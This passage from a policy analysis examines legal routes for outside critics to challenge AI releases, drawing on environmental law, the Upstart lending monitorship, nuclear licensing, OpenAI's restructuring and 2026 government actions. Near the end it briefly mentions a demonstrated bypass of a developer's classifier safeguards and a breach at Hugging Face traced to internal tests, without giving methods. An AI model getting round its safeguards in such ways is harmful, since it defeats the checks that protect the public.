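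This is less encouraging for the researcher than it looks, because the two risks add up very differently across a large group. NRDC had nearly 500,000 members, and the court inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. If each member's risk is independent of the others', the chance that at least one would get cancer because of the rule is about 92% on the industry's figure and 98% on the EPA's.

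Joining a group of the same size would hardly help the researcher. There would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that the release killed about 5,000 members at once, and otherwise it would kill none. That is an average of half a death, which is arguably worse than a few nonfatal cancers. But the D.C. Circuit generally requires a "substantial probability" of injury. A large membership makes it likely that at least one member will get skin cancer, but it doesn't make a single catastrophe any more likely.

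NRDC also had much better numbers than an AI researcher could offer. Both sides in that case relied on a quantitative model that the EPA's expert had built. No accepted model estimates the probability that a given AI release will cause a catastrophe, so a judge would have to choose between experts' guesses.

Even for ordinary health risks, the NRDC decision may go further than courts would go now. The same court had first dismissed the case because it considered the annual risk trivial, but changed its mind after the EPA's expert explained that lifetime risk was a more suitable measure. Other appeals courts disagreed about how large an added risk had to be. Sturkie and Logan examined four D.C. Circuit decisions from November 2006 to January 2008 and found that the court avoided deciding the issue in an environmental case. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused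 to let an environmental group rely on the statistical likelihood that some of its many members would suffer harm. Mank's article on that case considers whether the NRDC ruling survives it.

NRDC had standing but lost. It had relied on decisions by the countries that signed the ozone treaty, and the court held that these decisions were not law a court could enforce.

A hospital would be a better plaintiff than the researcher, because it could point to a specific danger to itself if tests showed that the unreleased model could break into the hospital's software. A campaign group could sue on behalf of a member such as the hospital, provided that the case fits the group's purpose and does not require the member to take part. But the group would have to learn of the test results before the release.

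### How citizen suits work

Environmental law has the longest record of letting private critics enforce safety duties. *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) reports that every major US environmental statute allows citizen suits. The Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, is typical.

Suppose a factory keeps discharging more of a chemical into a river than its permit allows. Before suing, someone who fishes there must notify the factory, the EPA and the state of the violation, and then usually wait 60 days. In that time the factory can start complying, or the government can take it to court. If the government sues and pursues the case diligently, the person who fishes there cannot bring a separate suit, but can join the government's case if it is in federal court.

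If neither happens, the angler can sue. They need standing, and they must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that the Act's citizen suits do not cover wholly past violations. Proof is often easy to find because the factory must measure its discharges and file public reports. A judge can fine the factory and order it to comply. The fines go to the US Treasury rather than the angler, but the court may order the factory to pay the angler's legal and expert costs, which lets people without much money sue.

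A similar procedure would have suited the Midas complaint fairly well. Midas could have sent OpenAI a notice, and the company would have had 60 days to add the safeguards or persuade the state that it did not need them. If the attorney general had not responded, Midas could have asked a court to interpret the framework, provided it met the court's standing rules.

But 60 days is a long time to leave a dangerous model in use. The procedure also does little about a release still being planned, because no violation has begun. The federal law on solid and hazardous waste is closer to what AI critics would need, since it also allows suits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment.

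Private suits could make officials work harder, or give them an excuse to leave the work to others. Langpap and Shimshack tested which happens in environmental enforcement. They used features of the judiciary as instrumental variables, factors that should affect the number of private suits but not influence regulators in any other way. They needed these because people may sue most where pollution is worst or regulators are weakest, which would make a simple comparison of places with many and few citizen suits misleading. They found that citizen suits increased government monitoring but significantly reduced government sanctions.

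The result depends on the assumption about judges, which may not hold. Judges receptive to citizen suits may also be receptive to the government's own cases, and regulators may plan accordingly. If the finding is right and applies to AI, private suits would bring developers more official scrutiny but fewer official penalties. Critics would then gain only if their own suits made up for the drop in official penalties.

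Legal scholars usually treat public and private enforcers as substitutes. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* defends letting them overlap, and points out that US law already does so in many fields. A second enforcer is most useful when the first lacks the money, information or will to act. Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, proposes giving agencies a larger say over when private parties can sue. For AI, this would let an agency allow private suits over a duty when it lacked the staff to enforce that duty alone, and stop allowing them if they brought too many weak cases to court.

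### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which checks that products follow EU rules. The complainant does not have to show any injury. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures, but the article does not require it to open an investigation or reach a decision.

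Article 85 is also poorly suited to complaints about frontier models, because only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. A national authority that receives a well-founded complaint about such a model can ask the Commission to act.

Article 89 lets critics complain about these models directly only if they are downstream providers, meaning companies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems. Their complaint must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for suspecting a breach. The article does not specify how the AI Office must respond. A downstream provider may know a model's faults well from working with it, but it depends on the developer for access and may not want a dispute.

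The scientific panel's alerts under Article 90 carry more weight because they come from the EU's own expert advisers. The panel must give reasons for an alert, and the Commission must inform the European AI Board, on which member states sit, before using its powers to assess the matter. If the Commission chose to investigate, it could end up restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. An outside researcher with alarming test results would have to persuade the panel to raise an alert, and even then the Commission might not follow it up.

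Only Article 110 leads to a court. It adds the AI Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce under the EU's directive on representative actions. An organisation officially approved to bring such cases can seek an injunction against a company whose breach of the Act harms, or may harm, consumers as a group. It does not have to prove that any individual consumer suffered a loss or that the company was negligent, so it avoids most of the difficulties the researcher would face in a US federal court. But it must still prove a breach that affects consumers, which would be very hard for a model the developer is still testing or uses only in-house.

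## Duties to consider or adopt a safer design

A right to complain or sue is only as useful as the duty it enforces, and SB 53 mostly requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves. A legislature could instead require developers to consider or adopt safer designs that critics propose. Under a duty to consider, a developer would have to study the alternatives and publish its findings, but could still release the system as planned. Under a duty to adopt, it would have to choose the safer alternative unless the law provided an exception.

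### Environmental impact statements

The best-known duty to consider alternatives is in the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970. Before a federal agency decides to build, fund or approve certain projects, it must prepare an environmental impact statement that describes the project's significant effects and identifies feasible alternatives that would reduce them.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a Supreme Court case about a railway, shows how this works. In 2020 seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board to approve an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Board published a draft environmental impact statement, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. Agencies traditionally answer such comments in the final statement, which in this case was more than 3,600 pages long. The Board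 found that the line could do significant harm, including to local wetlands, but approved it in December 2021 because it thought the transport and economic benefits were greater.

NEPA allowed it to do that, as the Supreme Court had held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a proposed ski resort on an unspoiled mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service had studied five levels of development, from none to a resort with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. It found that traffic and wood smoke from new buildings in the valley would pollute the air, and suggested that the county limit fireplaces and stoves. The Forest Service decided to issue a permit although the county had not agreed to these limits.

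An appeals court held that the Forest Service had to reduce the harm and have a detailed plan for doing so. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency must discuss protective measures in reasonable detail, but the Act does not require it to adopt them.

The Court also held that an agency does not have to analyse the worst case when it cannot make a reasoned assessment of a project's effects. Federal regulations had once required such an analysis, but by then they required only a summary of the credible evidence and an evaluation by generally accepted scientific methods. The Court thought this was a reasonable way to avoid overemphasising "highly speculative harms". A similar rule would suit AI developers, because there is no accepted way to estimate catastrophic risk.

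Opponents can ask a court to review an impact statement, and for decades some courts reviewed them aggressively. In the Utah case, the D.C. Circuit cancelled the railway's approval in 2023 because the Board had not fully analysed the extra oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that courts must defer to an agency's choices about what to study, and in how much detail, if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The Board did not have to study the effects of separate drilling and refining projects, especially as it had no authority over them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might not have to study what other companies build with its model.

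The Court added that even a deficient statement does not necessarily invalidate an approval. To overturn the approval, a court needs some reason to believe that the agency might have rejected the project if it had done the analysis properly. The lawyer Sean Marotta predicts in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* that more projects will therefore go ahead even when a court finds a mistake.

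People who know the system well disagree about whether impact statements affect decisions. William Brown, who spent more than a decade as chief environmental officer of the federal agency that manages offshore energy, writes in *DOGE should use AI to fix environmental review* (2025) that decision-makers rarely even read them. But Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, complain that some lower courts made NEPA a powerful tool for defeating major projects.

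Both could be right, because officials may ignore a statement when making a decision and still lose years defending it in court. Construction of the Utah railway had not begun by May 2025, more than three years after the Board approved it. NEPA's critics and supporters disagree about how common such delays are, but in this case the opponents' leverage came from the lawsuit, not from persuading the Board.

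A duty to consider might also work less well for AI than for railways, because an AI developer would be studying its own project, while the Surface Transportation Board was studying somebody else's. Unless the law also required official approval, nobody outside the developer would have to weigh the results before the release.

### Laws that require the safer choice

Under the California Environmental Quality Act, which goes further than NEPA, a public agency should not approve a project that would do significant environmental harm if a feasible alternative or protective measure would substantially reduce that harm. But the agency can approve the project anyway if it finds the alternatives infeasible and explains in writing which economic, social or other benefits outweigh the remaining harm. An opponent who identifies a feasible alternative therefore makes the agency either adopt it or defend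 a specific reason for refusing.

Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act of 1966 is stricter. The federal government may approve a road through a public park only if there is no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan minimises the damage as far as possible. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Memphis residents challenged a six-lane motorway through a city park. The government argued that it could weigh the park against the cost and disruption of other routes.

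The Supreme Court pointed out that a route through a park will nearly always win that comparison, because the land is already public and nobody has to move. It concluded that officials could reject the alternatives only if those routes had unusual problems or extraordinarily high costs. The motorway was never built through the park. AI developers are in a similar position to the road planners, since the widest release will usually earn the most money. A law that only required them to balance safety against cost would probably change few releases.

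Under the Clean Air Act, a large new power plant in an area with fairly clean air must limit its pollution to what the "best available control technology" can achieve, after the permitting authority has considered costs and other effects. Critics can therefore demand that the plant use a cleaner method if one is available and affordable.

### Who defines the project

Even under a duty to adopt a safer design, a company can rule out an alternative by describing its project narrowly enough. In the Seventh Circuit's *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2007), Prairie State wanted to build a power plant next to a coal mine in Illinois and burn the mine's high-sulphur coal. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the plant should burn cleaner coal from elsewhere. The EPA answered that this would mean redesigning the project, which was planned around the mine's coal. The law required the best controls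 for the plant Prairie State had proposed, not a different plant.

The court accepted this. It acknowledged that there is no obvious line between adding a control and redesigning a plant, so it left the EPA to draw one "within reason". It added that if a company had planned to buy high-sulphur coal from a distant mine, switching to cleaner coal might well count as a pollution control, since the plant would be bringing in its fuel anyway. Whether cleaner coal could be required therefore depended on what kind of plant the company had set out to build.

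Opponents of coal plants had also tried to make permitting authorities treat a different technology, which turns coal into gas before burning it, as the required control for every new plant. Power Magazine welcomed the Prairie State decision because it thought the type of plant should be settled before anyone chose the controls. This order makes planning easier, but critics can then discuss safety only after the company has made the most important choice.

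An AI developer could likewise define its project so narrowly that safer designs don't qualify as alternatives. If it describes the project as "an autonomous coding assistant for all subscribers", restricting the assistant to vetted users would count as a different project. To prevent this, a statute could have a regulator define the purpose after hearing from critics, or require the developer to describe what users need instead of the product it wants to sell.

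Chemical plants are a closer comparison with AI developers in one respect, because regulators have made private companies review their own designs. In 2008 New Jersey began requiring plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to review inherently safer technology, such as storing less of a chemical or replacing it with a less dangerous one. A plant had to justify to the state any decision that a safer option was infeasible, but it did not have to adopt the feasible ones. This was still a duty to consider, although a plant would have found it awkward to tell the state that it did not intend to use a workable safer option.

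### The search for a fairer lending model

Outside critics have already obtained an independent search for a better version of one company's AI model. Upstart runs a US lending platform on which banks and investors fund the loans. Its machine learning model predicts whether applicants will repay, using some unusual information, including where they went to college.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Several senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, joined the advocacy group in pursuing the matter.

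Before anyone tested its model, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group counted, on average, the same as other colleges.

In December 2020 Upstart signed an agreement with the two groups that required it to hire Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The monitor would test whether the model put any legally protected group at a disadvantage and, if so, whether a less discriminatory model could predict equally well. That year the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models, in a letter promising not to take enforcement action on certain matters.

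The critics' case rested on a duty to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) explains that a lending practice could be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. A court would first ask whether the practice disproportionately harmed a protected group. If it did, the lender would have to show that the practice served a legitimate business need. The challenger could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need reasonably well. But the law did not specify how much accuracy a lender had to give up, and this became the main dispute.

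The monitor compared approval rates using a ratio. If a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.8. The monitor considered a ratio below 0.9 enough to justify looking for an alternative, provided the gap was also statistically significant. Among the groups the monitor could reliably test, only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.9, in early 2021 and again in early 2022.

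This did not prove that Upstart had broken the law, and the monitor noted that such gaps are common in credit models. The monitor also found no good evidence that any single input was a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not test whether the model combined inputs into a proxy.

To find alternatives, the monitor's technical team trained many versions of the model with different combinations of inputs and different training settings. It measured each version's prediction error and its effect on each group. Most versions were either too inaccurate or no fairer than the existing model. The monitor concentrated on two of the rest:

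| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Added prediction error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, at 0.9 or above |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would have gained from either model, because it earns a fee on each accepted loan. Its lenders and investors might have lost money, and they could take their money elsewhere. But the profit estimates depend on the existing model's predictions being exactly right, and the monitor knew they were not. The existing model overestimated defaults, so some of the people it rejected would have repaid.

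### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The monitor's answer began with the uncertainty in Upstart's own measurements. Upstart tests a model by dividing past loans into equal folds. It trains the model on all but one fold, checks its predictions on the fold left out, and repeats this for every fold. The average error over five folds had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the test on similar loans, there would therefore be about a 68% chance that the new average would be within 10 points of the original.

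The monitor argued that Upstart must have considered any result in that range good enough, since it was willing to use a model that might perform anywhere within it. The monitor reasoned that an alternative should therefore be good enough if its average error fell within the range. Model 2's average error did, but Model 4's did not.

Two other tests supported Model 2 or the reasoning behind it. The first measured only how well the models identified borrowers who would default, and Model 2 did essentially as well as the existing model. In the second, the monitor trained a simplified model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor was cautious about this result, partly because it had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

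Upstart rejected the method because it thought the company should compare the two models directly. If both models predict outcomes for the same loans, both will do worse on an unusually hard fold. Subtracting one model's error from the other's removes much of that shared variation, so the comparison can detect small differences. A model could be slightly less accurate on every fold and still fall within the monitor's 10-point range.

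Upstart had the better argument about how to tell which model is more accurate. But the monitor was asking whether the difference was large enough to matter to the business, which a direct comparison doesn't show, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant with enough data. The monitor's method also had a weakness, because a standard error shrinks as the number of tests grows, so the accuracy Upstart would have to give up depended partly on how often it tested. With 15 folds instead of five, the range would have been closer to 5 points, and Model 2 would still have passed, but narrowly.

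The monitor might have resolved this by asking how much profit or accuracy Upstart gave up for other reasons. It reported that some lenders tolerate a 5% decline in a model's performance before rebuilding it, and apply the same limit when considering fairer alternatives. Upstart replied that its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor conceded that a court might agree with Upstart, and it knew of no case that had decided a comparable question.

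### What Upstart had to change

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor could only recommend that Upstart use the same method on future versions. Outside testers of frontier AI would often run into this problem, since a developer may replace a model before critics have worked out a better version.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The company tested for disparities before every update, used the 0.9 threshold and improved its search for alternatives. But it rejected the monitor's standard for when to adopt an alternative. After long discussions the parties declared an impasse, which was still unresolved when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

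That refusal made the rest much less effective. Developers build a model to score as well as possible on their chosen measure, so a fairer version will often score slightly worse. A company that rejects every alternative that scores any worse can search diligently before each update and almost never adopt a fairer version. Relman Colfax warned that such testing could become "window-dressing".

Upstart had developed a technique in which a second model detects disparities in the first and helps correct them. The company said this could substantially reduce disparities, but it planned to use the technique for that purpose only when the approval ratio fell below 0.8. The monitor did not verify the company's claims. Upstart also proposed a special lending programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, but the monitor and the two groups declined to help design or endorse it. In public,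 the company called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge" (National Mortgage News, *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*).

The critics still achieved more than most outsiders do. They obtained access to a commercial model, an independent team to look for improvements, and public reports that other companies have since used. But this access depended on Upstart's consent, and the critics had no quick way to make the company accept the result. The public reports also omit the exact approval ratios and the definition of the error measure, so outsiders cannot check the central comparison.

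Both sides did agree that regulators should explain when they expect lenders to adopt a less discriminatory model, which amounts to a joint proposal for a clearer duty to adopt in AI lending. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record each safety challenge and how they responded to it. This is closer to a duty to consider, and it would apply to AI more broadly.

### Both duties applied to an AI release

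In the earlier dispute over a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, the developer might plan to release it to every subscriber with tools for browsing the web and running code. Critics might propose four alternatives: more classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests), a three-month delay so that other companies can fix their software, access for vetted users only, or no release. The table gives invented estimates for the first year. It includes only attacks that would not have happened without the model, and a major attack is one that shuts down something like a power grid.

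| Design | Serious attacks | Chance of a major attack | Revenue, as a share of the plan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | 100 | 1% | 100% |
| More classifiers | 30 | 0.9% | 95% |
| Three-month delay | 50 | 0.5% | 75% |
| Vetted users only | 5 | 0.2% | 20% |
| No release | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Under a duty to consider, the developer could publish this table, answer the comments and release the model as planned. Critics could sue if the developer had ignored vetted access, but after *Seven County* a court that followed the NEPA cases would give it wide discretion over what to study. Publishing the table might still embarrass the company into adding the classifiers, which would prevent 70 attacks for 5% of the revenue. Without the duty, the public might never learn that such a cheap improvement was available.

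Under a duty to adopt, the result would depend first on the purpose of the release. If the purpose is to give every subscriber a coding assistant, vetted access doesn't achieve it, and the developer has to consider only the classifiers and the delay. If the purpose is to help organisations find and fix flaws in their software, vetted access might achieve it almost as well as a general release. OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers would help critics argue that vetted access is a realistic option.

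The meaning of "feasible" would matter just as much. All four alternatives are technically possible, but if the law used Upstart's standard and excused the developer from any measurable loss, none would be compulsory, because each costs at least 5% of revenue. Under a standard like the monitor's, a developer whose revenue forecast was uncertain by 10% either way would have to add the classifiers, because a 5% loss would fall within the range it had already accepted. Under a rule as strict as section 4(f), it might also have to accept the delay, and it could reject vetted access only by showing that losing 80% of its revenue was an extraordinary cost.

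Real estimates would also be much less precise than those in the table. Suppose tests show only that the classifiers would stop between 20% and 90% of the attacks, and the law requires the developer to add them if they would stop at least half. Whichever side has the burden of proof, the critics or the developer, will probably lose. In fair lending cases the challenger has to prove that a better alternative exists, which is hard without the kind of access that Upstart gave Relman Colfax. A law that put this burden on AI critics would have to give them similar access, or few could meet it.

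Finally, the best alternative depends on which risk the law measures. The classifiers greatly reduce the number of attacks but barely affect the chance of a major one. Real filters could easily show the same pattern, since they tend to stop amateurs more reliably than the skilled groups capable of attacking a power grid. A regulator worried about major attacks would do better to require the delay or vetted access.

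If the law considered only risk, not releasing the model would always be the best option, so any workable duty to adopt a safer design has to allow for cost and benefit. Even the zeros in the bottom row may be misleading, because a rival might release a similar model that leads to many of the same attacks. Similarly, the Forest Service predicted that without any protective measures, the valley's air would fall below state standards even if nobody built the ski resort, because people would develop the private land nearby anyway.

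## Conditions attached to licences and approvals

If no law requires approval, a developer can release a system before resolving objections to it. When a company needs an official's approval to start, an unresolved objection can delay its start. A power company with a finished reactor but no operating licence pays interest on billions of dollars while it sells no electricity, so it has a strong reason to settle an objection. The official who grants the licence can also attach permit conditions, which are requirements whose breach can end the approval.

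This leverage belongs first to the official. Outsiders can try to influence how the official uses it, mainly by commenting on the application, intervening as a party to the proceeding, appealing against the decision, or later petitioning the official to suspend or revoke the approval.

### Nuclear licensing

US nuclear licensing allows all four, but they carry very different rights. Anyone may comment on the draft environmental study of a proposed reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must consider the comments, but commenting does not make anyone a party. Texas sent the NRC comments opposing a plan to store spent nuclear fuel in the west of the state. Fasken Land and Minerals, a company with oil interests nearby, asked to intervene, and the NRC refused. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that neither could challenge the licence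 in court, because the law lets only parties do that. Fasken could only challenge the NRC's refusal to admit it as a party, and it had already lost that case.

An intervenor is an outsider whom the NRC admits as a party. The Atomic Energy Act gives this right to anyone whose interest the proceeding may affect. The NRC mostly follows the federal courts' rules on standing, but it presumes that people who live within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor have standing. A licensing law for AI would need a test other than distance, because a model that anyone can use online can affect people wherever they live.

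The would-be intervenor must also offer at least one admissible contention, a specific claim about what is wrong with the application. The deadline is usually 60 days after the NRC announces the opportunity for a hearing. The intervenor must explain the basis of the claim, show that it matters to a finding the NRC has to make, support it with facts or expert opinion, and identify the part of the application they dispute. For example, a contention that the application assumes a maximum flood of three metres, supported by a hydrologist's report predicting five, would have a much better chance than a contention that the reactor is unsafe, which would fail. Intervenors generally cannot use a hearing to challenge the NRC's own regulations.

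The NRC tightened its rules for admitting contentions in 1989. Until then, an outsider could have one admitted without supporting evidence and look for the evidence after the hearing had begun. Opponents of a reactor can meet the stricter rule partly because most of the application is public. Critics of an unreleased AI model would have little hope of meeting it unless the developer had to publish its safety case.

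A three-member licensing board, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, hears the admitted contentions. The company has the burden of proof. The board can approve the licence, impose conditions or refuse, and the losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court.

Licensing boards have rarely refused a licence outright. In January 1984, after local intervenors had questioned the quality of construction at the Byron plant in Illinois, a board refused it a licence, saying it lacked confidence in the company's checks on its contractors. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, the company reinspected the work, and the licensing board approved the plant that October. Intervenors won more completely in 2012, when a board ruled that a proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland could not get a licence because a French company owned the applicant.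 The law bars foreign-owned companies from holding such licences, and the NRC's staff had already reached the same conclusion.

Intervenors can also win a smaller victory by showing that a reactor application leaves out a required analysis. The company can usually supply the analysis, which makes the contention moot. The public gets a better analysis, but the plans for the reactor may not change.

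Intervenors have lost some procedural rights. In 2004 the NRC made most hearings less formal, so board members now do most of the questioning and the parties have fewer ways to demand documents from each other. In May 2025, partly in response to complaints about delay, President Trump ordered the commission to streamline its hearings further and decide on new reactors within 18 months.

Once a nuclear plant has its licence, anyone, wherever they live, can petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to modify, suspend or revoke that licence. The NRC answers these petitions in writing, but courts generally will not review a refusal. A petitioner therefore has little more power than the Midas Project had when it complained to California's attorney general.

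### San Francisco and the driverless taxis

California's approval of driverless taxis shows that a well-informed objector may achieve little without a veto. A company needed permits from two state agencies, one from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate cars without a driver and one from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge passengers. San Francisco could not refuse either permit, although the cars used its streets.

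In December 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to let them charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport agencies objected the next month. They had collected reports of driverless cars stopping in traffic, entering emergency scenes and blocking fire engines. They wanted the companies to expand in stages while regulators gathered better data.

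The CPUC postponed its vote twice, then approved both requests on 10 August 2023 by three votes to one and set no limit on the number of cars. The city asked the CPUC to suspend the decision, and later to reconsider it. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, which the DMV had learned about from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. The California Public Utilities Commission also suspended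 the permit it had issued to Cruise. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

The city's objections may have helped delay the vote, but they did not prevent the approval or secure a cap on the fleet. They may also have made the DMV quicker to act in August, when a Cruise car hit the kind of vehicle the city had worried about. But the DMV's stated reasons for the October suspension were an accident that nobody had predicted and the company's account of it. Evidence that reached officials after the approval influenced their decisions far more than the evidence they had before it.

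### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

No US official licenses frontier models. In 2025, however, two state attorneys general obtained conditions on how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, because the company needed them not to oppose its restructuring. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to become a for-profit company that the nonprofit would no longer oversee.

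Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits in her state. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. Either could have asked a court to block the recapitalization.

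Outsiders lobbied both attorneys general. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked them to keep the nonprofit in control. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted the nonprofit's assets to go to a charity independent of the company.

In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Jennings's office attributes the change to her and Bonta. The letter's signatories got the main thing they had asked for, though officials who already agreed with them may have been largely responsible. Public Citizen did not get the independent charity it wanted.

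Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object to the revised plan. Under their most important terms for deployment decisions, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI also promised a contract that effectively gives the committee a right to approve the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

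The power to stop a system, the highest degree of leverage, belongs here to a committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit. The memorandum states that the committee already had the authority to halt releases, and refers to powers the board gave it in September 2024. The attorneys general mainly made it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly. OpenAI must notify California Attorney General Rob Bonta before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not let him veto the change.

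The committee's independence depends on who sits on it. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the for-profit company but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Delaware's terms required only one other nonprofit director to stay off the for-profit board, gave the nonprofit a year to comply, and allowed the rest to serve on both boards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

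Bonta can take a dispute over the terms to the San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI must make senior executives available to his office every quarter and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, such as to who controls the company. Outside critics have no part in these arrangements. The memorandum applies only to its two parties, and neither state's published terms require OpenAI to disclose what the committee decides.

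It is therefore hard to find out whether the committee has used its power. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI gave the model's behaviour as its reason for abandoning the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That reason does not identify who made the decision. The committee could have ordered it, approved it or only been told about it.

The committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could presumably have demanded tighter controls on the internal tests that led to the breach at Hugging Face. Afterwards, 15 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand that it stop those tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They could threaten to enforce consumer protection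 and privacy laws, but OpenAI did not need their approval for anything.

Delaware and California did not sign that letter. Delaware served its own investigative subpoena a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California's November lawsuit is before the same court that would hear a dispute over the memorandum, but the lawsuit rests on older and broader state laws. The memorandum may have been little use to Bonta because it mostly specifies who makes safety decisions and contains much less about what they must decide.

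### What the US government can stop now

Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026, created a voluntary system for testing frontier models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials can therefore test the models a company offers them and ask it to delay release, but the order does not make release depend on their approval.

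Companies may still find such a request hard to refuse. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month, it limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared the partners' details with the government. It also warned against making this degree of government oversight permanent.

The government used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A second version of the same model, Claude Mythos 5, lacked some of these safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both versions. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew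 both versions from everyone.

The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. According to Perez, the government did not publish the directive, state its legal basis or disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic answered that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear and fair process set by statute.

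An outsider did prompt this stop. According to Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the think tank Third Way, another company had found the weakness and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the directive to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials, a level of access few academics or campaign groups could get.

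To get its models back on the market, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Sexton complains that the government did not explain why it lifted the restrictions. An outsider who thought the restrictions had ended too soon would have had no official reasoning to dispute.

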